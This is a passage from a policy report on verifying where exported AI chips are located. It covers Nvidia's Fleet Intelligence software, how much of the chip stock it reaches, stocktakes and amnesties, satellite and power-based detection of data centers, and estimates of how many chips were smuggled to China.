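A rule for chips that do not respond has to set out how long BIS waits, what the owner must then provide and what happens if the explanation is inadequate. The implementation plan notes that most flooding attacks last only hours, so BIS could repeat the challenge for a week before questioning the owner. The plan would also require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. These reports would explain why many chips are silent, and BIS could treat the rest as missing if the owner did not account for them within a few more days.

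Several modules going silent together is often more informative than a single missing reply. A data center with 8,000 modules would have, on average, fewer than one permanent failure a week. If 64 modules went silent in the same week while the rest kept answering, an inspector should visit. Exempting isolated networks would create an obvious loophole unless inspectors visited them regularly. O'Gara and colleagues regard the conflict between remote checks and networks cut off for security as unresolved.

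To deter owners from ignoring location checks, some proposals would have the chip slow down or stop if it could not confirm its location. IAPS describes how mobile networks reject phones reported stolen, but an AI chip can calculate without an outside network, so the chip itself would have to enforce the restriction. That would make its firmware a more valuable target, and a false alarm could interrupt an honest customer's work. The implementation plan would delay such measures until the location checks had been thoroughly validated.

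### What smugglers and states could afford

Eight servers containing 64 H100s would be worth about $3.2 million, based on a reported order described by CNAS in which servers containing 2,400 H100s were worth $120 million. IAPS estimates that renting a private line costs roughly $100–1,500 per mile per month, depending on the region, so the 1,600 miles from Guangzhou to Singapore would cost between $160,000 and $2.4 million a month. Even at the lowest price, a year's rent would be 60 percent of the value of the eight servers. A smuggler with so few chips would more likely disconnect them and hope that nobody followed up.

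The same private line would cost the ring behind the $120 million order about 2 to 24 percent of the order's value each year. The ring could also pay for technical specialists, and help from someone at an internet provider would make the deception easier. The alleged Super Micro scheme, with its thousands of replica servers, suggests that a large ring will go to considerable trouble to get past an inspection. But the private line could defeat only a check that used calibrated distances, and the ring would have to keep its false measurements consistent for as long as BIS kept checking.

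A registry makes this harder, because each chip has to appear near its own recorded site. IAPS argues that a smuggler would need chips registered within a few hundred kilometers of their real destination. Its example is a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, and moved about 100 kilometers to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A private line over that distance would cost roughly $7,800–117,000 a month. Many owners near a border could not prove their location even if they were honest, so dense landmarks are most valuable there.

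A state may already own the cables, employ people who can attack chips and have agents who can reach nearby landmark servers. It cannot send a signal faster than light, but it may not mind being caught. Once the chips were inside its borders, it could disconnect them and refuse to answer questions. BIS would learn that the chips were missing and who last held them, which might help it stop the next shipment but would not recover the missing chips.

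### Whether an evadable check is worth having

Hoefer calls mandatory tracking "regulatory theater" that would burden responsible US companies and do little to disrupt bad actors. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that enforcement will never prevent all smuggling but can detect and disrupt large rings. Location checks would help by producing leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. IAPS compares them to a spam filter, which is useful even though sophisticated senders get past it.

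The evidence for this reply comes mostly from modeling. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. The results depend on assumptions about how smugglers behave, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling the added costs would deter is "unknowable." Still, a check that costs only a few dollars per chip can be worthwhile without catching most smugglers. Hoefer's objection is stronger if honest companies have to spend much of their time explaining false alarms.

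The value of an imperfect check also depends on how BIS uses a passing result. If the check only adds warnings to existing enforcement, a smuggler who evades it leaves BIS about as well off as it would have been without the check. However, some supporters want to use location checks to allow more exports. Tao Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that verification would let the United States ship more chips to countries that are "maybe semi-trusted." If BIS approved sales it would otherwise have refused, every successful evasion could send additional chips to users the controls are meant to exclude. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* supports wider access to allied and neutral markets for companies that add security features, but not to China or Russia, because of the risk of circumvention.

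## Nvidia's location software and the chips already shipped

Any remote location check needs software on the chip owner's servers. Nvidia already offers such software through Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors a customer's data-center GPUs. Nvidia promotes it mainly as a maintenance tool for finding overheated, faulty and idle chips, but its reports can also show which chips a company is running and roughly where they are. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use the service.

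### What the software reads and sends

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, here an ordinary background program, not an AI system. The data center's administrator installs the agent on each server and enrolls the server with a code from the company's Nvidia account. The agent then reads the server's hardware specifications, identification numbers, network interfaces and software versions, according to *Usage*, a page of Nvidia's manual for the agent. It also collects the GPUs' temperature, power use, workload and errors. In its May 2026 launch post for the service, Nvidia said the agent gathers only data about the machine and its condition, and cannot change the server's settings.

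The agent sends these readings to an Nvidia cloud service, which displays them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a new server should appear there within one to five minutes, and the service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends.

Early versions of the software had bugs that would matter to an enforcement agency. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* include two, both now fixed. One showed duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell product. The other stopped a server from sending its first inventory if Nvidia's monitoring library could not detect one of the server's GPUs, so one broken chip in an eight-GPU server could have made the seven working ones look missing.

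### How it identifies and locates a chip

On newer chips, Fleet Intelligence uses attestation:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
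5. Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail and adds it to the customer's inventory.

The service repeats this check every day, or whenever the customer asks. But attestation works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a setup guide, confirms that the agent runs on Hopper chips without attestation.

| Generation | Examples | Can the agent monitor it? | Can Fleet Intelligence attest it? |
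|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin | Yes | Yes |

For the first three generations, identifying a chip depends on what the software on the server reports. The operator fully controls that server and can read the agent's source code, so a dishonest operator could write a version that reports the serial numbers of chips the operator has already sold. This weakness affects the H100 and H200, which are still valuable enough to smuggle.

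How the software determines location is less well documented. Reuters first reported the feature in December 2025, in a story The Star also ran as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). An Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. That should be enough to indicate the country. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) likewise describes a combination of server data and communication delay.

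Neither the launch post nor the manual page explains how the service converts delay into a location. The reliability of the result depends heavily on which messages Nvidia times. If Nvidia times a reply that the GPU itself has just signed, the speed of light limits how far away the chip can be. If it times only the agent's routine messages, a computer in Singapore could send them on behalf of chips in Shanghai.

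The dashboard also groups servers into "compute zones," which can represent a data center, a state or a country. The operator names the zone when it enrolls a server and could type "Johor" for a server in Guangzhou, so the zone is useful only as a claim for BIS or Nvidia to test. The zones are not evidence that the software can detect where the hardware is, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* took them that way.

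### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. The company stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026.

Nvidia then began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware on November 6, 2026, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This gave companies that wanted Nvidia's endorsement a reason to enroll, but they could still operate without partner status.

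Nvidia announced the broader requirement on November 30, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the company said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products were still there.

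The release omits most of the details that would determine how much the requirement achieves. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not given a start date, listed the chip models covered or explained what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside an audit. The choice of models is especially important because a neocloud with only H200s could comply fully and still provide no attestation.

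"Neocloud" is also a loose term. It might not cover a company that says it is buying servers for its own use, as the buyer in the alleged Super Micro scheme did. The requirement also seems not to cover large general cloud providers or American-owned data centers overseas.

An auditor would probably start with the inventory reports that Fleet Intelligence produces. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request a report with Nvidia's digital signature, which lets the auditor detect later changes. But a signed list of H200s would still be only as accurate as the data the operator's servers had sent to Nvidia.

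The operator can stop reporting by running a single command that deletes the agent's credentials. The dashboard records when each server last reported, so Nvidia could notice that one had stopped, but it could not switch the chips off. Its main means of pressure is its control over future supply, which could work well on a growing cloud company that wants next year's chips but poorly on a shell company that planned to buy only once.

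Some sellers expect customers to accept the software if it makes approval easier. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would promise to implement it if that helped customers in Malaysia get approved for GPUs (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). He was more worried about the new export rules, which add compliance requirements for customers who have already passed background checks.

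### How much of the stock it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. In its launch post, the company describes a larger fleet of "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs across its own cloud service.

The 100,000 covered GPUs are a tiny share of the installed base, meaning all the AI chips already shipped and still usable. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had as much computing power as more than 15 million H100s. That figure measures performance and includes every major maker, so it is not directly comparable with a count of Nvidia GPUs. The covered GPUs would provide about 0.7 percent of the estimated total if they were all H100s, or about 1.5 percent if they were all B200s, which have about 2.3 times the 16-bit performance of an H100. The true share is probably lower, because the stock has grown since the estimate.

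Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China through 2025. That would be nearly three times the computing power of the GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, even if all of those were B200s.

The requirement for neoclouds should raise coverage considerably, but nobody can calculate the increase until Nvidia specifies which companies and models it applies to. A better measure of the requirement's success would be the share of controlled chips outside the United States that have recently passed attestation. This would exclude American chips that were never at risk of illegal export.

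### Which older chips an update could reach

Extending the software to older chips can mean adding them to an inventory or making them prove their identity. Operators can already do the first by installing the agent on an A100 or an H200. The second may require new firmware and, on some chips, may be impossible.

Hopper is the more promising case because the chips already have Confidential Computing keys and a basic delay check has worked on an H100. Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs in servers that are not using Confidential Computing, but it does not yet do this for Hopper, though an update might change that. In December 2025, the Nvidia official told Reuters that the company was examining options for both Hopper and Ampere.

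Ampere chips are less likely to support reliable location verification because they have fewer security features than Blackwell chips. Firmware can change how a chip uses a key, but it cannot add protected circuits to a finished chip. If Ampere chips could not produce a trustworthy signature, BIS would have to rely on inspections or physical fingerprints.

The data center's operator would install any update, perhaps with a firmware package from the server builder. The work is manageable, but a company with 1,000 servers that updated 50 a night would need 20 nights, and it would have to move customers' work off each server first. Nvidia could not install updates remotely through Fleet Intelligence, because its agent only reads data.

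The holder of a diverted chip has good reason to refuse to install the agent, because the chip works without it and contact with Nvidia's servers could reveal the chip's location. Nvidia could make enrollment a condition of warranty repairs or new drivers, the software that lets an operating system use the GPU. But a buyer of smuggled chips may not expect a warranty, and could keep an old driver or get a new one from another customer.

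An update that diverted chips never receive can still help investigators, because it shortens the list of chips they have to consider. Suppose Nvidia sold 10,000 H200s to buyers in one region and 500 of them have been diverted to China. If the lawful owners enroll 80 percent of their chips and none of the diverted chips are enrolled, 7,600 chips will report their location and 2,400 will not. Diverted chips will make up 21 percent of those 2,400, compared with 5 percent of all the chips sold. If the lawful owners enroll 98 percent, only 690 chips will not report, and 72 percent of those will be diverted.

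This works only if Nvidia or BIS has a list of the original 10,000 chips and operators must prove each chip's identity. If operators could enroll chips by serial number alone, a smuggler could report the 500 missing chips as present, and they would come off the list of suspect chips.

### How the untracked share falls

The old chips become a smaller part of the total as new ones arrive. Suppose there are 10 million untracked chips, the total stock doubles every year, and from now on every new chip is tracked. After *n* years, the untracked share is

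1 ÷ 2<sup>*n*</sup>

It therefore halves each year, even if nobody updates or retires a single old chip. If makers track only a fraction *c* of new chips, the untracked share is

(1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ 2<sup>*n*</sup>

The difference soon becomes large:

| Years from now | Total stock | Untracked share if all new chips are tracked | Untracked share if 60 percent are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 100 percent | 100 percent |
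| 1 | 20 million | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| 2 | 40 million | 25 percent | 55 percent |
| 3 | 80 million | 12.5 percent | 47.5 percent |
| 4 | 160 million | 6.25 percent | 43.75 percent |

In the last column, the share will not fall below 40 percent however long the policy lasts. Gaps in coverage of new chips are therefore a more lasting problem than the old chips. A requirement that applied only to some neoclouds would soon stop reducing the share.

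The untracked share would fall faster if owners retired old chips. If they scrapped 10 percent of the remaining old chips each year and the total stock still doubled each year, about 6.6 million old chips would be left after four years, or 4.1 percent of the total. If the stock grew by only 25 percent a year, the untracked share would take about three years to halve.

The untracked share of chips would shrink faster when measured by computing power than by number of chips, because new chips are more powerful. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the world's stock was doubling about every seven months. If that rate continued and every new chip were tracked, untracked chips would provide about an eighth of the total after 21 months.

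Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s would be 4.4 percent of a stock of 15 million, and about 0.5 percent after the stock doubled three times, but they could still do the same amount of work. The smaller share is reassuring for a government trying to stay ahead of a rival. It is less so for one worried about a dangerous use that needs a fixed amount of computing power, since the old chips would still be enough for it.

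### Stocktakes

Governments could account for old chips before they wear out by ordering a stocktake, in which every owner declares the chips it holds on a certain day. All owners should use the same day, because otherwise one company could declare 500 modules and then lend them to another company, which would declare them again.

Officials would then compare the declarations with sales records. Suppose Nvidia and the server builders have records of 50,000 H200s that went to one country. Owners declare 46,500, documents account for another 1,200 that left legally, and recyclers have certified the destruction of 300. The remainder is

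50,000 − 46,500 − 1,200 − 300 = 2,000 chips

Nuclear inspectors call this kind of comparison a material balance. If the sales records include serial numbers, officials can also tell which 2,000 chips are missing and who first bought them. The missing chips have not necessarily been diverted, since some small owners may never have heard of the stocktake and some chips may be in boxes or repair centers.

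The declarations need checks too, since an owner could list chips it no longer has. Officials could challenge Blackwell chips remotely and inspect a random sample of the others. A full count is easiest in countries with a few large data centers and hardest where resellers have sold single servers to universities and small companies. The count could provide a starting figure for a future international agreement.

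US officials could order American companies to take part in the stocktake and make participation a condition of new export licenses. They would have much less influence over a foreign company that already had all the chips it wanted, unless its government also joined.

### Amnesties

A company that bought a used server in good faith may discover that someone in the supply chain broke the export rules. If declaring the server could lead to a fine or seizure, the company has a reason not to declare it. An amnesty would let the company register the server's chips by a deadline without punishment for past breaches.

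A general amnesty would reward smugglers, and it could encourage more smuggling if traders expected another one. A narrower amnesty could cover only final users who had bought the chips without knowing of the breach, kept them in a country where BIS would normally grant a license, and named the seller. BIS would get evidence against the seller in return for giving up a weak case against the buyer.

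Such an amnesty would bring in few chips from China. Companies there would have to identify themselves to the US government and might lose their suppliers, and they don't need anyone's permission to keep running the chips they already have. BIS now considers H200 licenses case by case, so in principle it could offer some Chinese holders legal status. But that would give holders of smuggled chips the same legal status that other buyers had to apply for before getting theirs.

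An amnesty would also strengthen a registration deadline, because fear of punishment would no longer explain why an honest owner had failed to register.

### Chips from AMD and Google

Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia's GPUs, but US export controls apply to other makers' chips that meet the same performance thresholds. AMD's MI300X performs about 654 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 654 × 16, or about 20,900, well above the H200's 15,800. Like Nvidia, AMD sells its AI chips through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, so they can pass through many of the same resellers.

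If Nvidia's chips were the only ones tracked, some smugglers would probably switch to AMD's. The switch would not be easy for every buyer, because much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A large company with skilled engineers could manage it more easily than a small one.

Google has mostly kept its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in its own data centers and rented out access to them. It can therefore count the chips itself, and the main risk is that a prohibited customer will use them remotely. As Google begins to place TPUs in other companies' buildings, it will need custody records and location checks like those for GPUs.

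Epoch AI attributed a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips in January 2026, and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. If those shares held, even perfect tracking of new Nvidia chips would leave close to 40 percent of that computing power untracked.

One registry could cover chips from different makers if each maker supplied the same basic information. Caliptra, the open key-protection component that Nvidia, AMD and Google have agreed to adopt, could make their chips' proofs of identity easier to compare. The makers could also share a network of landmark servers, as long as each company's chips could sign the servers' challenges.

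## Finding large AI clusters from power, heat and satellite images

Governments and researchers can find a large AI cluster without help from its owner or the makers of its chips. The cluster uses a great deal of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat, and the equipment that brings in the power and removes the heat is hard to hide. Observation from outside works as well for Huawei's or Google's chips as for Nvidia's, including chips sold before anyone proposed tracking them, but it can't identify the individual chips inside a building.

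### How much electricity a cluster uses

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers includes a formula for the electrical load of a given number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.74

Multiplying the chips' own power consumption by 1.74 gives IT power, the electricity used by all the computing equipment, including the rest of the servers and the network. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for most others, gives the site's peak load, including cooling.

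A B200 in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks uses up to about 1.2 kilowatts. Its share of the IT power is therefore 1.2 × 1.74, or 2.1 kilowatts, and its share of the whole site's load is 2.5 to 2.9 kilowatts.

| Number of B200s | IT power | Whole site | Ordinary users with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 MW | 2.5–2.9 MW | Large hospital, cold-storage warehouse |
| 10,000 | 21 MW | 25–29 MW | Paper mill, chemical plant, large university campus |
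| 100,000 | 209 MW | 250–290 MW | Aluminum smelter, very large cryptocurrency mine |

Older chips each use less power than newer ones but need more to do the same work. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s use about 150 MW before cooling. About 44,000 B200s could do the same work on roughly 90 MW. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so after three years a cluster with the same computing power needs only about a quarter of the electricity. Future clusters as powerful as today's will therefore be much harder to spot.

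### What optical images show

Ordinary satellite photographs are most useful while a data center is being built. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to see land being cleared and large buildings rising. At 50 centimeters per pixel, an analyst can recognize most of the equipment outside a finished building, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires 30 centimeters per pixel or better. A recent high-resolution image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, and clouds can spoil it.

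Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. A big flat-roofed building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Analysts can also use a series of dated satellite images to check a company's claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image taken 18 days before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

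The cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their computing power. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, with cooling towers or large chillers outside. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one beside a building this small stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel. A site of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

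Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### Waste heat

Thermal infrared images can show whether a site is running, which ordinary photographs can only suggest. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax used a drone to examine a 50 MW data center unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place across the roof but uniformly cold, which showed that the unit was not yet operating.

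Drones need access to the airspace, and the resolution of older thermal satellites is too coarse for most sites. A pixel from Landsat-8, a US government satellite, covers 100 by 100 meters, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of one. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promotes such images as a way to detect when a data center goes live, but the images do not show what kind of work produces the heat. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu plans to use the same approach on blast furnaces and cement kilns. A cryptocurrency mine would resemble an AI data center even more closely, because it is also a building full of processors.

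### Power supply and water

In the United States, a substation usually looks like a gray slab covered with transformers and steel frames. In China, it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible. A substation's size gives a rough idea of how much power it can deliver. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity for another of about the same size. The utility later planned to supply another 150 MW, which supported that inference. But a substation next to a data center may serve other customers nearby.

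A utility's records are more direct. An AI cluster that trains models draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers have flat loads too. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Utility records can therefore produce a list of candidates, if the utility cooperates.

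An operator can stay out of those records by generating its own electricity, but large gas turbines are visible. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permits for 15. A state with more to spend could use a small nuclear reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s.

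Water use is a useful clue only at sites with evaporative cooling, since a site with air-cooled chillers may use very little. Evaporating a liter takes about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 100 MW of heat this way would use about 42 liters a second, or 3.6 million liters a day. That is roughly the household use of 12,000 Americans. Power stations and paper mills also use a great deal of water, so high water use alone doesn't identify a data center.

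### Permits and purchases

Backup generators burn diesel, so US data centers normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number and size of their generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak load, although at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly lower. Permits also reveal planned buildings. Permits are much harder to find in some countries than in others, and an operator trying to hide a data center could describe it as a factory.

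Purchase records can lead to a site that nobody has noticed. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a LessWrong forum post, proposes combining many kinds of records to find undeclared data centers, much as banks combine records to detect money laundering. It mentions a tool built to estimate Ukraine's computing capacity by searching government procurement records.

Sales data can already identify the owners of most leading AI chips, but not the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of these, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat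 as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

### From fans to an estimate of computing power

Epoch AI rarely has a list of the chips at a site, so it usually works backwards from the cooling equipment:

1. It identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures them.
2. It estimates the capacity of each unit from a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
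3. It adds up the units and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment, such as lighting, to get the IT power.
4. It infers the type of chip from its estimates of what the owner bought in the previous quarter.
5. It divides the IT power by the power per chip and by 1.74 to get the number of chips, then converts the total to H100-equivalents.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, each 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the flow in the permit corresponds to a capacity of 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW.

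Most estimates are less exact. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures Epoch AI had, but Epoch AI had used some of those figures to tune the model. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Based on the product specifications, the estimate of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

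Using more sources helps in estimating a data center's power. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on cooling equipment, chip numbers and direct reports of capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, is a good test of these methods because Huawei's chips are outside any American tracking scheme. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, puts the site at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, but Epoch AI counts only two because the third lacks the cooling that AI chips would need.

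| Date of image | What Epoch AI saw | Estimated IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 finished, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4's fans turning and cars parked in front | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5's fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |

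Epoch AI can tell that a fan is turning because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade leaves colored streaks in the image.

If the estimate of 170 MW of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, the true figure is between about 120 and 240 MW. The computing power is less certain still, because no image shows the chips. Epoch AI infers that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, based on Huawei's ownership of the site and the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha site supports 199,000 H100-equivalents with 237 MW. If the chips at Horinger were as efficient, 170 MW would support about 143,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

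The images also don't show how many racks are empty. Epoch AI corrects for this with a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the Horinger area. It expects Building 6 to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, out of a reported capacity of 100,000. The building would add 135 MW, or about 1.8 kilowatts for each installed chip, which is plausible for a chip that uses about 1 kilowatt by itself.

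Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Clusters far smaller than the largest can therefore be visible from space, but Huawei did not hide this one, which began with an official ceremony.

### The chance of finding a hidden site

There is much less evidence about deliberately concealed sites. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW), but it was not tested on concealed sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an undisguised site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable, but that nobody can rule out a concealed one of 10,000 to 100,000. They do not give a probability.

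The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing power China could hide under a US–Chinese agreement on AI if it had begun a competent effort to divert chips a year earlier. According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Epoch AI estimated the world total for January 2026 at 15 million H100-equivalents, so that share would be 15,000 to 210,000, and the upper figure is more than twice Horinger's capacity. *Introducing Plan A* gives a related estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both figures come from modeling, and the group says it remains very uncertain. They also assume access to customer records, so they do not measure what satellites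 could find alone.

Public databases can't be used to estimate the chance of detection either. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States. Epoch AI reports a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts for 96 sites, an average of 157 megawatts each. Many of the missing sites may be smaller rather than hidden.

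Someone hiding a large cluster would probably avoid exotic sites such as the seabed. Teague and colleagues considered putting 100,000 H100s in capsules there. In open coastal water, natural temperature variations would probably hide the heat from satellites. But only about 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables, and repairs would be a constant problem. Even on a smaller cluster of 16,384 H100s, Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped unexpectedly about every three hours.

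Teague and colleagues think a cluster would be easier to hide in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. An underground site still has to get rid of its heat, but in satellite images the digging may look like other underground construction. Nearby sensors could pick up vibrations from the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country, and the operator could dampen the vibrations.

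Dispersing the chips may be simpler than either. An operator could split 100,000 B200s among 100 buildings, each drawing as much power as a large hospital. Training one large model would be harder because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances, but running many copies of a finished model would be affected much less.

### Whose chips are inside

Most known smuggling is too small to see from above. By Teague and colleagues' figure, the 2,400-H100 order that CNAS described would need about 3.6 MW before cooling. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes smugglers took to China would need about 990 MW if they were all H100s. But they could be spread among China's many legitimate data centers, where they would add to cooling loads that analysts already expect to see.

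The same problem arises in any shared building. If one tenant has 10 MW of AI servers and the others have 40 MW of ordinary ones, the cooling towers outside serve all of them. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company rents the chips, even at sites it has studied closely. Images also cannot show whether the chips were diverted.

Imagery is more useful for checking a claim about a known address. A site running 10,000 B200s must be able to power and cool about 21 MW of computing equipment. If a buyer claims to have that many running at a site, but a satellite image shows a small warehouse with two air-conditioning units on the roof, BIS has good reason to send an inspector.

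## What tracking adds to export enforcement

How much BIS would gain from any of these methods depends partly on how many chips smugglers divert, and nobody has counted them. Tavenner cites more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, which is close to two different estimates. Epoch AI's median for those years is 466,000 chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about 378,000 physical chips, because newer models count for more than one H100. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) covers only 2024.

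| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000–1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips would account for roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of its range, they would account for most of it.

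### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One estimate starts with indictments and press reports, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

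The other calculation starts with sales inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

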